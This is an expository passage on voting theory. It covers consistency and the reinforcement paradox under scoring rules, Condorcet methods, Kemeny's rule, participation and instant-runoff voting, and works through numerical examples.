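The mathematician Donald Saari studied a weaker requirement in 1991. If two groups choose exactly the same set of winners, the merged group must choose that set. This allows scoring rules with thresholds, such as plurality voting in which a candidate loses only if a rival has at least 10% more votes. Suppose A trails B by 100 votes to 109 in one district, so both win, and A leads by 111 to 100 in another, so A wins alone. Young's consistency requires A to win the merged election alone, but under the threshold rule A and B both win, with 211 votes and 209. Saari's condition does not apply here, because the two districts chose different sets of winners.

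### Singling out one scoring rule

Plurality, Borda and the other scoring rules all satisfy the conditions in Young's theorem. To single out one of them, later authors have usually added one or two conditions and shown that only one scoring rule meets them all.

Young's characterisation of the Borda count came before the general theorem and has a separate proof. It uses neutrality, consistency, faithfulness and cancellation. Faithfulness requires that when there is only one voter, that voter's favourite wins. Cancellation requires that all candidates tie if every pairwise majority comparison is a tie.

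These conditions imply that the winners don't depend on who casts which ballot, so anonymity need not be assumed separately. Two voters with opposite rankings cancel out, whoever they are. Suppose Ann votes A > B > C, and then Bob joins with C > B > A and Carol with A > B > C. Bob and Carol cancel, so adding them doesn't change the winners. Ann and Bob also cancel, so removing them leaves Carol in Ann's place with the same winners.

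Smith, and later Peter Fishburn and William Gehrlein, showed that Borda is also the only positional scoring rule, apart from composite ones, that never elects a candidate who loses to every other candidate in one-to-one majority comparisons. Plurality can elect such a candidate, as in Zwicker's 303-voter profile, where two thirds of the voters rank the winner last.

A candidate is dominated if every voter ranks the same rival higher. Jeffrey Richelson proved in 1978 that plurality is the only anonymous, neutral, continuous and consistent rule whose outcome never changes when a dominated candidate drops out. Stephen Ching later showed that the theorem holds without continuity. Borda's outcome can change when a dominated candidate drops out.

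| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| A > B > C | 3 |
| B > C > A | 2 |

Every voter prefers B to C. With C in the race, B wins the Borda count with 7 points to A's 6. Without C, A wins by 3 to 2. Under plurality, A has 3 votes and B has 2, with or without C.

Dominique Lepelley showed in 1992 that plurality is also the only anonymous, neutral, continuous and consistent rule that always elects a candidate whom more than half of the voters rank first.

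Merlin's general objection to these results is that a characterisation shows that a rule breaks a condition somewhere, but not how often. A rule that violated a condition in only 1% of profiles would still count as failing it.

### Ballots that are not rankings

Young's theorem covers only ranked ballots. It does not apply to approval voting, because a ranking does not determine which candidates a voter approves. Myerson's 1995 theorem allows any finite set of possible ballots. Neutrality then requires that every renaming of the candidates have a matching renaming of the ballots. The theorem shows that every consistent rule satisfying neutrality and continuity (which Myerson calls the overwhelming-majority condition) is a scoring rule.

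Under a scoring rule where each voter names a single candidate, neutrality means that a ballot gives the same number of points to every candidate it does not name. The rule therefore depends only on whether the named candidate gets more points than the others, fewer or the same number. Faithfulness requires that it get more, so the rule is plurality. *A generalization to networks of Young's characterization of the Borda rule* (2022) includes this result, which Sekiguchi first proved in 2012, and does not assume continuity for it.

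Approval ballots allow more than one consistent rule. A rule might give each approved candidate one point, or it might divide one point equally among them. By Fishburn's 1978 theorem, approval voting is the only rule for these ballots that satisfies neutrality, consistency and disjoint equality. Disjoint equality requires that when there are only two voters and they approve no candidate in common, all the candidates they approve tie. Suppose one voter approves A and the other approves B and C. Approval voting gives each candidate one point, so all three tie. Dividing each voter's point gives A one point and B and C half a point each, so A wins alone and the rule fails disjoint equality.

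Score voting on a fixed scale also falls under Myerson's theorem. With three candidates and ratings from 0 to 5, for example, there are 216 possible ballots. The theorem does not require the points to equal the ratings, so a rule could count a rating of 5 as ten points, or rescale each ballot so that its highest rating becomes 5. Marcus Pivato extended the theorem in 2013 and gave conditions that single out range voting.

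Chebotarev and Shamis include a theorem by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers that arrives at the sum of ratings without using consistency. In the theorem, voters assign a numerical utility to each candidate. The rule must treat voters alike, respect unanimous preferences, and compare two candidates using only the numbers given to those two. The result must also stay the same if any voter adds a constant to all their numbers, or if everyone multiplies theirs by the same positive factor. Only ranking the candidates by total utility meets all these conditions. The theorem does not apply directly to a scale from 0 to 5, because a voter who has given someone a 5 cannot add anything to it.

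*Voting with Partial Orders* deals with voters who leave some candidates uncompared. In its example, a user prefers Instagram to Facebook and Facebook to TikTok, prefers Gmail to Yahoo, and does not compare Uber with anything. Instagram, Gmail and Uber are top choices, since the user ranks nothing above them. One rule gives each of them a point. Another gives each top choice a point for every app it beats, so Instagram gets 2, Gmail 1 and Uber 0. On complete rankings both rules elect the plurality winner. Both belong to the paper's Plurality Class, whose rules give all candidates below the top the same points and top choices at least as many. The paper characterises this class with consistency and other conditions, and does the same for a similar class based on last places. Unlike complete rankings, partial orders can have different shapes, so a rule must also settle how much each shape of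 ballot counts.

Lederer (2025), in *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain*, studies candidates in a fixed order, such as starting times for a dinner, where each voter reports a range. The rules always pick one winner and don't have to treat the candidates alike. Lederer characterises position-threshold rules. For each candidate, these rules count a voter as 1 if their whole range lies at or before that candidate, 0 if it lies entirely after, and a fixed fraction otherwise. The winner is the earliest candidate at which the voters' average exceeds a threshold.

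Suppose the fraction and the threshold are both ½, and five voters report 6–7, 7–8, 8–9, 9 and 7–9 o'clock. The average is 0.1 at 6 o'clock, 0.4 at 7 and 0.6 at 8, so the dinner starts at 8. These settings give the endpoint-median rule, which picks the median of all the voters' start and end points.

Position-threshold rules are consistent because the average for a merged group lies between the averages of the two original groups. If both groups choose 8 o'clock, both averages are above the threshold at 8 and not above it at any earlier time. The merged average is on the same side of each of these thresholds, so the merged group also chooses 8 o'clock.

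Besides consistency, the characterisation uses anonymity, unanimity, a weakened form of continuity, and robustness. Robustness requires that the result stay the same when a voter removes the first or last option from their range. If the removed option was the winner, the result may instead move to the option now at that end of the range. Lederer weakens continuity because the full version is incompatible with always choosing a single winner. If the ballots tie exactly, one extra voter may have to decide the result, however many times the tied ballots are copied.

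### Electing committees

When an election fills several seats, a committee scoring rule gives each possible committee points from each ranked ballot, based only on the positions of its members. Suppose six voters have the ranking A > B > C > D, four have D > C > B > A, and there are two seats. One rule adds the Borda scores of the members and elects A and B, with 34 points. The Chamberlin–Courant rule counts only the Borda score of each voter's favourite member. It elects A and D, with 30 points, because every voter has their first choice on that committee, while A and B get only 22.

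Skowron and colleagues prove that committee scoring rules are the only rules for ranking committees that are anonymous, neutral, continuous and consistent and satisfy committee dominance. Committee dominance requires one committee to rank at least as high overall as another if, on every ballot, its best-placed member ranks at least as high as the other's best-placed member, its second-best at least as high as the other's second-best, and so on. Consistency here is the stronger condition, which applies to each pair of committees.

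Points for committees add across districts just as points for single candidates do, but there may be too many totals to report easily. With 20 candidates and 10 seats, there are 184,756 possible committees, each with its own total.

With approval ballots, the corresponding rules are called approval-based committee counting rules. The points a voter gives a committee depend only on how many of its members the voter approves and how many candidates the voter approves in total. *Consistent Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules* (2017) characterises these rules by anonymity, neutrality, consistency, continuity and a weak efficiency condition. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* has an example with 100 voters and three seats. Sixty-six voters approve a, b and c, 33 approve only d, and one approves only e. Here are the points three committees get under three counting rules.

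| Committee | 1 point for each approved member | 1 point if any member is approved | 1 + ½ + ⅓ points for the first, second and third approved members |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | **198** | 66 | 121 |
| a, b, d | 165 | 99 | **132** |
| a, d, e | 100 | **100** | 100 |

All three rules are consistent, but they elect different kinds of committee. The first elects the most popular candidates, the second gives each voter a representative, and the third is roughly proportional. Consistency therefore does not determine how well a committee should represent minorities.

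Young's proof does not carry over directly to committees because it relies on being able to rename any pair of candidates as any other pair. Two committees may share a member while two others share none, and no renaming of candidates can turn one pair of committees into the other. Skowron and colleagues therefore first study a broader class of rules, which give points to pairs of committees and may produce cycles. They prove that these are exactly the anonymous, neutral, continuous and consistent ways of comparing committees two at a time.

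For committees of one, this class includes ordinary majority comparison, in which each ballot adds +1 or −1 to the margin between two candidates. Because margins add across groups of voters, the majority comparison of each pair is consistent, even though the comparisons together may form a cycle.

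## Condorcet methods: tallies add up, but winners can flip

Pairwise matrices add across districts, as in the 21-voter example, so any Condorcet method that needs only the matrix is summable. With ten candidates, each district would report 90 numbers.

Minimax is one such method, because the matrix shows every candidate's worst defeat. Another is ranked pairs, which goes through the majorities from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. A third is Black's method, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner if not.

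These methods can disagree only when there is no Condorcet winner, which with three candidates usually means the majorities form a cycle. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proposed resolving such a cycle by ignoring the smallest of the three majorities. If A beats B by 7, B beats C by 5 and C beats A by 1, C's win over A is ignored and A wins. Brandt and colleagues show that with three candidates, minimax, ranked pairs, Dodgson's method and several others all reduce to this proposal.

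District winners are less reliable than district matrices, but they are sometimes enough to determine the overall winner. Because margins add, a candidate who is the Condorcet winner in two groups is also the Condorcet winner of the merged group. Young and Levenglick note that Condorcet methods are therefore consistent as long as every group has a Condorcet winner. Consistency can fail when one of the groups has none.

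### A proof with nine voters

Here are nine voters in two groups.

| Ranking | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 2 | 0 |
| B > C > A | 2 | 0 |
| C > A > B | 2 | 1 |
| A > C > B | 0 | 2 |

The margins are as follows, and the last column is the sum of the two before it.

| Margin | Group 1 | Group 2 | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | +2 | +3 | +5 |
| B over C | +2 | −3 | −1 |
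| C over A | +2 | −1 | +1 |

Group 1 has a cycle, but a voting method must still elect somebody. Suppose A is among the winners. In Group 2, A beats B by 3 to 0 and C by 2 to 1, so every Condorcet method elects A alone. A consistent method must then elect A when the two groups are merged. But among all nine voters, C beats both A and B by 5 to 4, so a Condorcet method must elect C.

Choosing another winner in Group 1 does not help. Relabeling A as B, B as C and C as A leaves the group's six ballots the same overall, so relabeling Group 2 in the same way produces the same problem for B. Group 2 then has two voters with the ranking B > A > C and one with A > B > C. Repeating the relabeling produces the problem for C.

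Keyvan Kardel found this proof by shortening older ones, and Zwicker's handbook chapter also gives it. The proof does not assume that the method treats all voters equally, treats all candidates equally, or uses only the matrix. It needs only half of consistency, the requirement that a candidate who wins in each group also wins when the groups are combined.

Young and Levenglick's own argument covers any number of candidates and shows that every cycle causes the same problem. It starts with a group of n voters in which every candidate loses to another. The method elects a candidate X, and another candidate Y beats X by k votes. Doubling the group doesn't change the winner under a consistent method, but Y now beats X by 2k. Then n + k voters join who rank X first and Y second, along with n voters who rank Y first and X second.

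Among the newcomers, X beats Y by k and beats everyone else unanimously, so X is their Condorcet winner. In the merged electorate, Y still beats X by k. Y also beats every other candidate, because all 2n + k newcomers prefer Y to that candidate and they outnumber the 2n original voters. So Y is the Condorcet winner of the merged electorate, although X won both groups.

### Why the winner flips

A scoring rule elects the candidate with the highest total, and totals add across groups of voters. Minimax instead compares candidates by their worst pairwise margins, which can't be added this way.

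| Candidate | Worst margin in Group 1 | Worst margin in Group 2 | Sum of the two | Worst margin among all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2, against C | +1, against C | −1 | −1 |
| B | −2, against A | −3, against A and C | −5 | −5 |
| C | −2, against B | −1, against A | −3 | +1 |

A's weakest comparison is with C in both groups, so those two margins add. C's weakest comparison is with B in Group 1 and with A in Group 2. C loses both of those comparisons, but each time the other group prefers C by a larger margin, so C beats both rivals when the groups are combined.

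Any other way of resolving cycles has the same problem, because being a Condorcet winner requires two or more margins to all be positive. Each margin is a sum over voters, but the condition that all of them are positive is not a sum. Young's proof described the profiles that elect a given candidate as a region, which must be convex if the method is consistent. Here A wins at the profiles of Group 1 and Group 2, but C wins at the point halfway between them, so A's region is not convex.

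### How few voters it takes

At a lecture in June 2022, the economist Hervé Moulin asked for the smallest number of voters at which the clash is unavoidable. Brandt and colleagues found that the answer is eight for three candidates, using a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Their method that avoids the paradox with up to seven voters is minimax with a tie-break based on points, which depend on the ranking and sometimes on whether the number of voters is even. The method is too elaborate for a real election, but it proves that eight is the minimum.

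For eight voters, no short proof works for every Condorcet method, and the computer's proofs refer to hundreds or thousands of profiles. If the method treats all voters alike, a proof fits on a page. If it also treats all candidates alike, as almost all real methods do apart from tie-breaks, five voters are enough.

The five-voter proof goes as follows.

1. A single voter has the ranking C > A > B. C is the Condorcet winner and wins.
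2. Two other voters have the rankings A > B > C and B > A > C. If C were among their winners, consistency would make C win when the single voter joins them. But A is the Condorcet winner of those three voters. So C does not win among the two, and by symmetry A and B tie.
3. Three further voters have the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. By symmetry, all three candidates tie.
4. Merge the two voters from step 2 with the three from step 3. Consistency requires A and B to tie, since they are the shared winners. But A beats each rival by 3 to 2, so a Condorcet method must elect A alone.

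Black's method is consistent for up to four voters and three candidates, and so is minimax if the Borda score breaks ties. Most other Condorcet methods in the comparison are already inconsistent with four voters.

### What scoring rules miss

The merged profile in step 4 also shows what a scoring rule gives up.

| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| A > B > C | 2 |
| B > A > C | 1 |
| B > C > A | 1 |
| C > A > B | 1 |

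A and B each have two first places, two second places and one last place. Every positional scoring rule therefore gives them equal points and cannot elect A alone, even though A is the Condorcet winner. Florian Grundbacher noticed that this one profile is enough to rule out all positional scoring rules, including composite ones, as Condorcet methods.

One could object that a tie is a mild failure. With a few more voters, the Condorcet winner loses outright.

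| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| A > B > C | 4 |
| B > C > A | 3 |
| B > A > C | 2 |
| C > A > B | 2 |

A beats both B and C by 6 to 5. But B is ranked first on five ballots to A's four, and in the top two on nine ballots to A's eight. So B wins under plurality, Borda, antiplurality and every other positional scoring rule that never gives a lower place more points than a higher one, except the rule that gives every place the same points. No profile with fewer than 11 voters has this property.

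Condorcet showed the conflict in 1785 with an 81-voter example in which the Condorcet winner loses under every rule that gives strictly fewer points to each lower place. Together with Young's theorem, the five-voter profile gives a second proof that no anonymous, neutral and continuous Condorcet method is consistent.

### Kemeny's rule

A rule can meet both demands if it outputs a ranking of the candidates instead of a winner. John Kemeny proposed choosing the ranking with the smallest total distance to the ballots, where the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of candidates they put in opposite orders.

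An equivalent method that is easier to compute gives each possible ranking one point each time a voter agrees with it about a pair of candidates. The ranking with the most points wins. The pairwise matrix is enough to calculate these points. For example, the ranking A > B > C scores the number of voters who prefer A to B, plus the number who prefer A to C, plus the number who prefer B to C. The method is therefore summable, because districts can send their matrices to be added together.

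Kemeny left open whether to minimize the total distance or the total of squared distances. Young and Levenglick found a reason to prefer plain distances, because they always put a Condorcet winner first and squared distances sometimes do not. If a majority prefers x to y, no winning ranking can have y immediately above x, because swapping them would reduce the total distance without affecting any other pair. So no candidate can be immediately above a Condorcet winner, who must therefore be first.

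Kemeny's rule is also ranking-consistent, because it is in effect a scoring rule whose candidates are the possible rankings. Each ranking's total is a sum of points over voters, so a ranking with the highest total in each of two groups also has the highest total when the groups are merged.

Young and Levenglick proved that Kemeny's rule is the only neutral Condorcet method that is consistent. Their definition of a Condorcet method requires more than placing the Condorcet winner first. If a majority prefers x to y, no winning ranking may have y immediately above x. If x and y tie, swapping them in a winning ranking where they are adjacent must give another winning ranking. Even with a much weaker condition, which concerns only candidates who tie with every rival, they found just three neutral and consistent rules: Kemeny's, Kemeny's with every winning ranking reversed, and the rule that always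 declares all rankings tied.

*A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties* (Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues, 2018) treats Kemeny's rule as a special case of the "median rule", a method for groups that answer several linked yes-or-no questions. The median rule picks the set of answers with the most total support among all sets that contain no contradictions. It becomes Kemeny's rule when the questions have the form "is x better than y?" and cycles count as contradictions.

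This avoids the problem only partly, because two groups may agree on the winner but disagree on the rest of the ranking. For example, 38 voters could be split into two groups. Group 1 has seven voters with the ranking A > B > C, six with B > C > A and three with C > A > B. Group 2 has eight with A > C > B, seven with B > A > C and seven with C > B > A. The rankings score as follows.

| Ranking | Group 1 | Group 2 | All 38 |
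|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | **30** | 30 | 60 |
| A > C > B | 20 | **38** | 58 |
| B > A > C | 26 | 36 | **62** |
| B > C > A | 28 | 28 | 56 |
| C > A > B | 22 | 30 | 52 |
| C > B > A | 18 | 36 | 54 |

Both groups put A first, but the merged electorate puts B first. B is also the Condorcet winner in the merged electorate, beating each rival 20 to 18. The table resembles a plurality election in which two districts have different winners and a strong runner-up in both wins overall. No ranking won both groups, so ranking consistency does not apply.

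How useful this protection is depends on what the voters are deciding. If two expert panels produce the same complete order of priorities, combining their ballots will not change it. In an election for one office, voters care mostly about who comes first, and two districts ranking eight candidates will rarely produce the same complete order.

### Should a method have to be consistent?

*Phragmén's and Thiele's election methods* calls consistency "a very natural property", and many people who first hear of the reinforcement paradox assume that the method must be faulty. The argument for consistency has three premises.

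1. Each voter belongs to exactly one of the two groups, and the merged electorate contains nobody else.
2. If a method elects A from a group, then that group's ballots, taken together, support A at least as well as they support any rival.
3. If neither group's ballots support a rival better than A, then the ballots of both groups together do not either.

It follows that A should win the merged election, and the argument for excluding everyone who did not win both groups is similar.

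Nobody disputes the first premise, though one can ask which groups matter. Most of the divisions that McCune and Wilson consider don't match any real political grouping, and they suggest that a failure is more serious when the groups are meaningful, because the loser "might feel a more coherent sense of harm". It is easier to sympathise with a candidate who won both the city and the countryside but lost overall than with one who would have won two groups of voters that a computer put together after the election.

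Defenders of Condorcet methods can reject the second premise. In the nine-voter example, a method may elect A from Group 1, but four of the six voters there prefer C to A. Electing any of the candidates would have gone against a majority of the group, and one had to win. So it is misleading to say that the two groups agree on A. Group 1 prefers C to A by 4 to 2, Group 2 prefers A to C by 2 to 1, and together they prefer C by 5 to 4. This would not be surprising if A and C were the only candidates.

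If A beats every rival head-to-head in both groups, A also beats every rival in the combined electorate, so Condorcet methods elect A. Both groups can therefore elect A while the combined electorate elects someone else only if at least one group has no Condorcet winner. This makes such failures rare for minimax with three candidates. In large electorates, they affect 0.37% of the pairs of profiles with a shared winner, according to a result that Brandt and colleagues cite.

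A supporter of consistency can answer that a method should declare a three-way tie in Group 1 instead of picking A. Group 2, which prefers A, then breaks the tie. The two sides mainly disagree about whether a cycle is an empty tie.

Donald Saari is the best-known advocate of the view that such flips are a flaw in the Condorcet standard. The rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B put each candidate first once, second once and last once. Saari holds that these ballots, which form a cycle, cancel out, so adding them to an election should not change the result. Because adding them does change the pairwise majorities, Saari (1999) concludes that the Condorcet winner, as a standard for judging voting methods, "is seriously flawed". A consistent method that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike must also leave the winners unchanged when the cycle is added, because all three candidates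 tie in the cycle.

Cancelling removes all of Group 1 from the nine voters and leaves A as the winner. The Borda count also elects A, with 11 points to 10 for C and 6 for B. It counts the steps between candidates on each ballot. In Group 1, two voters rank A two steps above C and four rank C one step above A, so there are four steps each way.

Supporters of majority comparison reply that a ranking does not show how strongly anyone feels. A voter with the ranking A > B > C may think A barely better than C, and a voter with the ranking C > A > B may detest A. Counting steps therefore treats B's position as evidence about A and C, which makes the result depend on whether B stands. The Borda count elects A by 11 points to 10 with B in the race, but C wins by 5 votes to 4 without B.

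Foley and Maskin's *Condorcet Voting* (2025) has three principles, one of which is independence of this kind. If the serious choice is between two candidates, voters' opinions of a third should not affect it. The other two principles are that the majority's choice should prevail and that a compromise is better than either of two opposing extremes. Foley and Maskin rate Condorcet voting above plurality, runoffs and ranked-choice voting on all three, but their comparison leaves out Borda and score voting.

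Condorcet methods do not achieve full independence either. If three candidates form a cycle, the winner has lost head-to-head to one of the others and would lose the election if the third withdrew. Their advantage is limited to elections with a Condorcet winner, who still wins if any loser withdraws.

Score voting avoids part of this dispute by asking voters for the strength of their preferences instead of inferring it from positions. A voter who barely prefers A to C can say so, and if the ratings are meaningful, adding them makes sense. But one voter's 4 may not mean the same as another's. Majority comparison doesn't require ratings to be comparable, since each voter counts once for one side or the other.

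The choice depends on whose complaint is stronger. If C wins, A can object to losing after winning both groups. If A wins, five of the nine voters can object that they prefer C. Those five are a majority, and their complaint does not depend on how the electorate was divided. But in a country where districts announce their own results, A's complaint may do more to damage confidence in the count.

### When one voter joins

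Participation is the condition that a single voter joining the electorate never does worse by voting than by staying home. Scoring rules satisfy it as long as a lower place never earns more points than a higher one and a fixed order breaks any ties.

Participation overlaps with consistency but differs from it. A voter alone would elect their favourite under any sensible method, so if that candidate was already winning, consistency requires that candidate to keep winning when the voter joins. If the previous winner was the voter's second choice, consistency requires nothing, but participation still rules out a switch to their third choice.

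Conversely, a rule that gives candidates a point for each last place is consistent, but voters help the candidate they like least. *Condorcet's principle implies the no show paradox* (Moulin, 1988) gives examples showing that neither property implies the other.

Minimax with three candidates satisfies participation but not consistency. Suppose a voter with the ranking A > B > C joins. All of A's margins rise by 1, so A's worst margin rises by 1. All of C's margins fall by 1, so C's worst margin falls by 1. B's worst margin may rise or fall by 1.

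- If A was winning, A still wins, because nobody's worst margin can rise by more than A's.
- If B was winning, C cannot overtake B, because C's worst margin falls by 1 and B's falls by at most 1. The winner is A or B.
- If C was winning, the voter cannot get a worse result.

Brandt and colleagues show that, with three candidates, a Condorcet method always chooses from among the minimax winners if it satisfies participation and doubling every ballot never changes its result. Such methods can therefore differ from minimax only in how they break ties. This version of participation compares tied results by the voter's favorite candidate in each tie.

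Part of the reason comes from an argument that works for any number of candidates. Suppose Y beats X by k votes, and nobody beats Y by k or more. If the method elects X anyway, add k − 1 voters who rank X first and Y second. X must still win, or these voters would have done better to stay at home. But Y now beats X by one vote and beats everyone else too, so a Condorcet method must elect Y. The method therefore could not have elected X.

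With four candidates, minimax no longer satisfies participation. Here is an example with seven voters.

| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| C > A > B > D | 2 |
| D > C > A > B | 2 |
| B > D > C > A | 2 |
| B > A > D > C | 1 |

Two more voters then arrive, both with the ranking A > B > C > D. The candidates' worst defeats change as follows.

| Candidate | Worst defeat with seven voters | Worst defeat with nine voters |
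|---|---|---|
| A | by 5, against C | by 3, against C |
| B | by 1, against A and C | by 3, against A |
| C | by 3, against D | by 1, against B and D |
| D | by 3, against B | by 5, against B |

B wins when seven people vote, but C wins when two more join, although both newcomers prefer B to C. Their ballots strengthen A against B, which makes B's worst defeat bigger. They also strengthen C against D, which makes C's worst defeat smaller. This cannot happen with three candidates, because voters who rank A over B and B over C would put C last, so their ballots could not shrink any of C's defeats.

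The newcomers did not make their own favourite lose. Under minimax, that cannot happen when every voter ranks all the candidates without ties, because a new ballot improves its first choice's worst margin by 1 and no other candidate's by more. For the same reason, a new ballot cannot make its last choice win. Neither guarantee holds if voters can rank candidates equally. A ballot that ranks A and B joint first does not improve A's worst margin if that margin is against B, but it may still improve C's margin against D. *Condorcet's principle and the strong no-show paradoxes* (2014) proves that, under every Condorcet method with four or more candidates and equal rankings allowed, adding a ballot can make a candidate it ranks first lose, and can make a candidate it ranks last win.

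Moulin proved that, even with strict rankings, no Condorcet method can satisfy participation when there are four or more candidates and at least 25 voters. Kardel later reduced the number of voters to 21, and *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (Brandt, Geist and Peters, 2016) reduced it to 12. The 2016 proof starts from a profile that stays the same when A swaps names with D and B swaps with C, so it only has to consider a win for A or B. It then adds and removes voters so that participation limits who can win at each step. Every path ends at a profile whose Condorcet winner is a candidate that participation has ruled out.

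Some Condorcet methods can fail with fewer voters. With four candidates, minimax can violate participation with seven or more voters and Kemeny's rule with four or more, however they break ties. Methods that may leave ties unresolved can satisfy participation with more voters. The paradox becomes unavoidable for them at 17 voters if voters judge a tie by the best candidate in it, and at 14 if they judge it by the worst.

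The bound of 12 voters is exact for methods that always elect one candidate. For four candidates and up to 11 voters, the solver found a Condorcet method that satisfies participation. The method is a table that lists a winner for each of 1,204,215 possible sets of margins, and it picks a minimax winner in 99.8% of them. A committee of 11 choosing among four options could use this table, and no member would ever gain by staying away.

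## Instant-runoff voting: how elimination order breaks consistency

A Condorcet method can break consistency only when at least one group has no Condorcet winner. Instant-runoff voting (IRV) can break it even when every group has one, as in this example with 23 voters.

| Ranking | Group 1 | Group 2 | All 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| B > A > C | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| C > A > B | 0 | 3 | 3 |
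| C > B > A | 4 | 0 | 4 |

In Group 1, A has 4 first preferences, B has 2 and C has 4. B drops out, both of B's ballots pass to A, and A beats C by 6 to 4. In Group 2, A has 4, B has 6 and C has 3. C drops out, all three of C's ballots pass to A, and A beats B by 7 to 6.

In the merged count, A and B have 8 each and C has 7, so C drops out. Three of C's ballots go to A and four go to B, so B wins by 12 to 11 even though A won both groups. The Condorcet winner is B in Group 1, A in Group 2 and B overall.

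Two scoring rules applied to the same ballots give the following results, with the numbers in the order A, B, C.

| Method | Group 1 | Group 2 | All 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 4, 2, 4: A and C tie | 4, 6, 3: B wins | 8, 8, 7: A and B tie |
| Borda | 10, 12, 8: B wins | 17, 16, 6: A wins | 27, 28, 14: B wins |
| IRV (final round) | A beats C, 6 to 4 | A beats B, 7 to 6 | B beats A, 12 to 11 |

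Under plurality and Borda, the groups share no winner, so consistency does not restrict the merged result. Borda and IRV elect the same candidate in Group 2 and in the whole electorate. They elect different candidates in Group 1, where B has the most Borda points but the fewest first preferences.

### Wins over different opponents

In a three-candidate IRV count, first preferences decide which two candidates reach the final round. The final round is A against C in Group 1, but A against B in both Group 2 and the merged electorate.

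The one-to-one counts still add up across the groups. B leads A by 6 to 4 in Group 1 and trails by 7 to 6 in Group 2, so B leads by 12 to 11 overall. B's lead in Group 1 doesn't affect the result there because B has already been eliminated. It matters only in the merged count, where Group 2's ballots prevent B's elimination.

Group 2 can itself be split into two parts that B wins, even though A wins the group as a whole. The first part has two of the A > B > C voters, three of the B > A > C voters and all three C > A > B voters. A has only two first preferences there and is eliminated, and B then beats C by 5 to 3. The second part has the other five voters, and B beats A by 3 to 2. This repeats the paradox in the full electorate, which B wins although A wins both groups. McCune and Wilson give a 530-voter example in which a loser wins both parts and each part can be split again in the same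 way.

No IRV example without ties is smaller than Group 2. In *Minimal voting paradoxes*, Brandt, Matthäus and Saile (2022) looked for the smallest elections that produce each of nine paradoxes. They wrote each paradox as a set of linear inequalities and used a computer to search for whole-number solutions. With three candidates, the reinforcement paradox under IRV needs at least 13 voters.

### Two cases in which the shared winner is safe

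If two groups elect the same winner under IRV and eliminate candidates in the same order, that winner also wins the merged count. Each round of IRV is a plurality count, and plurality counts add as long as the same candidates remain in both groups. If C has the fewest first preferences in each group, C also has the fewest in total and is eliminated first in the merged count. Once C is deleted from every ballot, the same argument applies to the next candidate eliminated. In the last round, the same two candidates remain in both groups, and the winner's leads add.

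Some voting methods repeatedly remove the candidate with the lowest score under a positional scoring rule. In *Characterizations of Sequential Scoring Rules in Rank Aggregation*, Lederer proves that if such a method ranks candidates by how long they last, it is ranking-consistent except when ties occur. IRV shares this property with Kemeny's rule.

Ties can break consistency because they can give a group several valid elimination orders. Suppose B and C tie for last place in both groups, and the groups share only one complete order, in which C is eliminated first. B and C still tie for last place after the merger, so the merged result also includes orders in which B is eliminated first. Full consistency would allow only the shared order. A weaker condition still holds. If every order valid in one group is also valid in the other, the merged electorate produces exactly the first group's orders.

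If candidate A has more than half of all first preferences, no other candidate can win both parts of any split of the voters. A must have a majority in at least one part, because half or less in each would add up to half or less overall. A wins that part immediately. This holds for any number of candidates, so consistency can fail only when the combined election needs a second round.

### When the runner-up can win both parts

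McCune and Wilson use a few inequalities on the ballot counts to tell whether a three-candidate election is susceptible to the reinforcement paradox. This makes it easy to check many simulated and real elections without trying different ways to split the voters.

Let A be the IRV winner, C the plurality loser (the candidate with the fewest first preferences) and B the runner-up. The six rankings have these counts.

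| Ranking | Voters | Ranking | Voters | Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | X₁ | B > A > C | Y₁ | C > A > B | Z₁ |
| A > C > B | X₂ | B > C > A | Y₂ | C > B > A | Z₂ |

X, Y and Z are the candidates' first-preference totals, so X = X₁ + X₂, and likewise for Y and Z. No candidate has a majority of first preferences. A large electorate can be split so that B wins both parts if and only if two conditions hold.

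- B's first preferences, together with the C ballots that have B second, outnumber A's first preferences: Y + Z₂ > X.
- Fewer than half of the voters rank B last: Y + X₁ + Z₂ > X₂ + Z₁.

(These are McCune and Wilson's inequalities with the terms rearranged. In a small electorate, each needs an extra 1 on the right-hand side.)

B must meet both conditions. The winner of an IRV count beats at least one rival one-to-one, so fewer than half of the voters in each part rank B last, and the same is then true overall. The inequality with A also holds. A must come last in at least one part, because otherwise B would beat A one-to-one in both parts and therefore overall, which contradicts A's win. Where A comes last, B has more first preferences than A. In the other part, B either has more first preferences again or overtakes A with C's ballots. Adding the two parts gives Y + Z₂ > X.

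A longer proof shows that these conditions are also sufficient. It starts with every inequality that a suitable split must satisfy, with the numbers of ballots in one part as unknowns. It then removes the unknowns one at a time, by requiring each lower limit on an unknown to be no higher than each upper limit, until only the totals remain. Working back through the steps produces a split.

B can win one part with an outright majority of first preferences if B has more first preferences than A (Y > X) and beats C one-to-one (Y + X₁ > X₂ + Z). So if the first-round leader loses the final, such a split exists unless the leader would also have lost to the third candidate one-to-one, or is only one vote ahead in one of the two comparisons.

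McCune and Wilson illustrate this with 297 voters.

| Ballots | All voters | Part 1 | Part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| A > C > B | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| B first | 102 | 89 | 13 |
| C > A > B | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| C > B > A | 45 | 45 | 0 |

C drops out with 95 first preferences, and A then beats B by 150 to 147. Both basic conditions hold, since Y + Z₂ is 147, compared with 100 for A, and only 100 of the 297 voters rank B last. B also leads A by 102 to 100 on first preferences and beats C by 152 to 145, so an outright majority in one part is possible.

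In Part 1, A has 88 first preferences, B has 89 and C has 95. A is eliminated, and B beats C by 137 to 135. In Part 2, B wins outright with 13 of the 25 first preferences. Part 1 contains all of C's ballots but few enough of A's that A finishes last. A would have beaten B there by 138 to 134, but A is eliminated before the two are compared.

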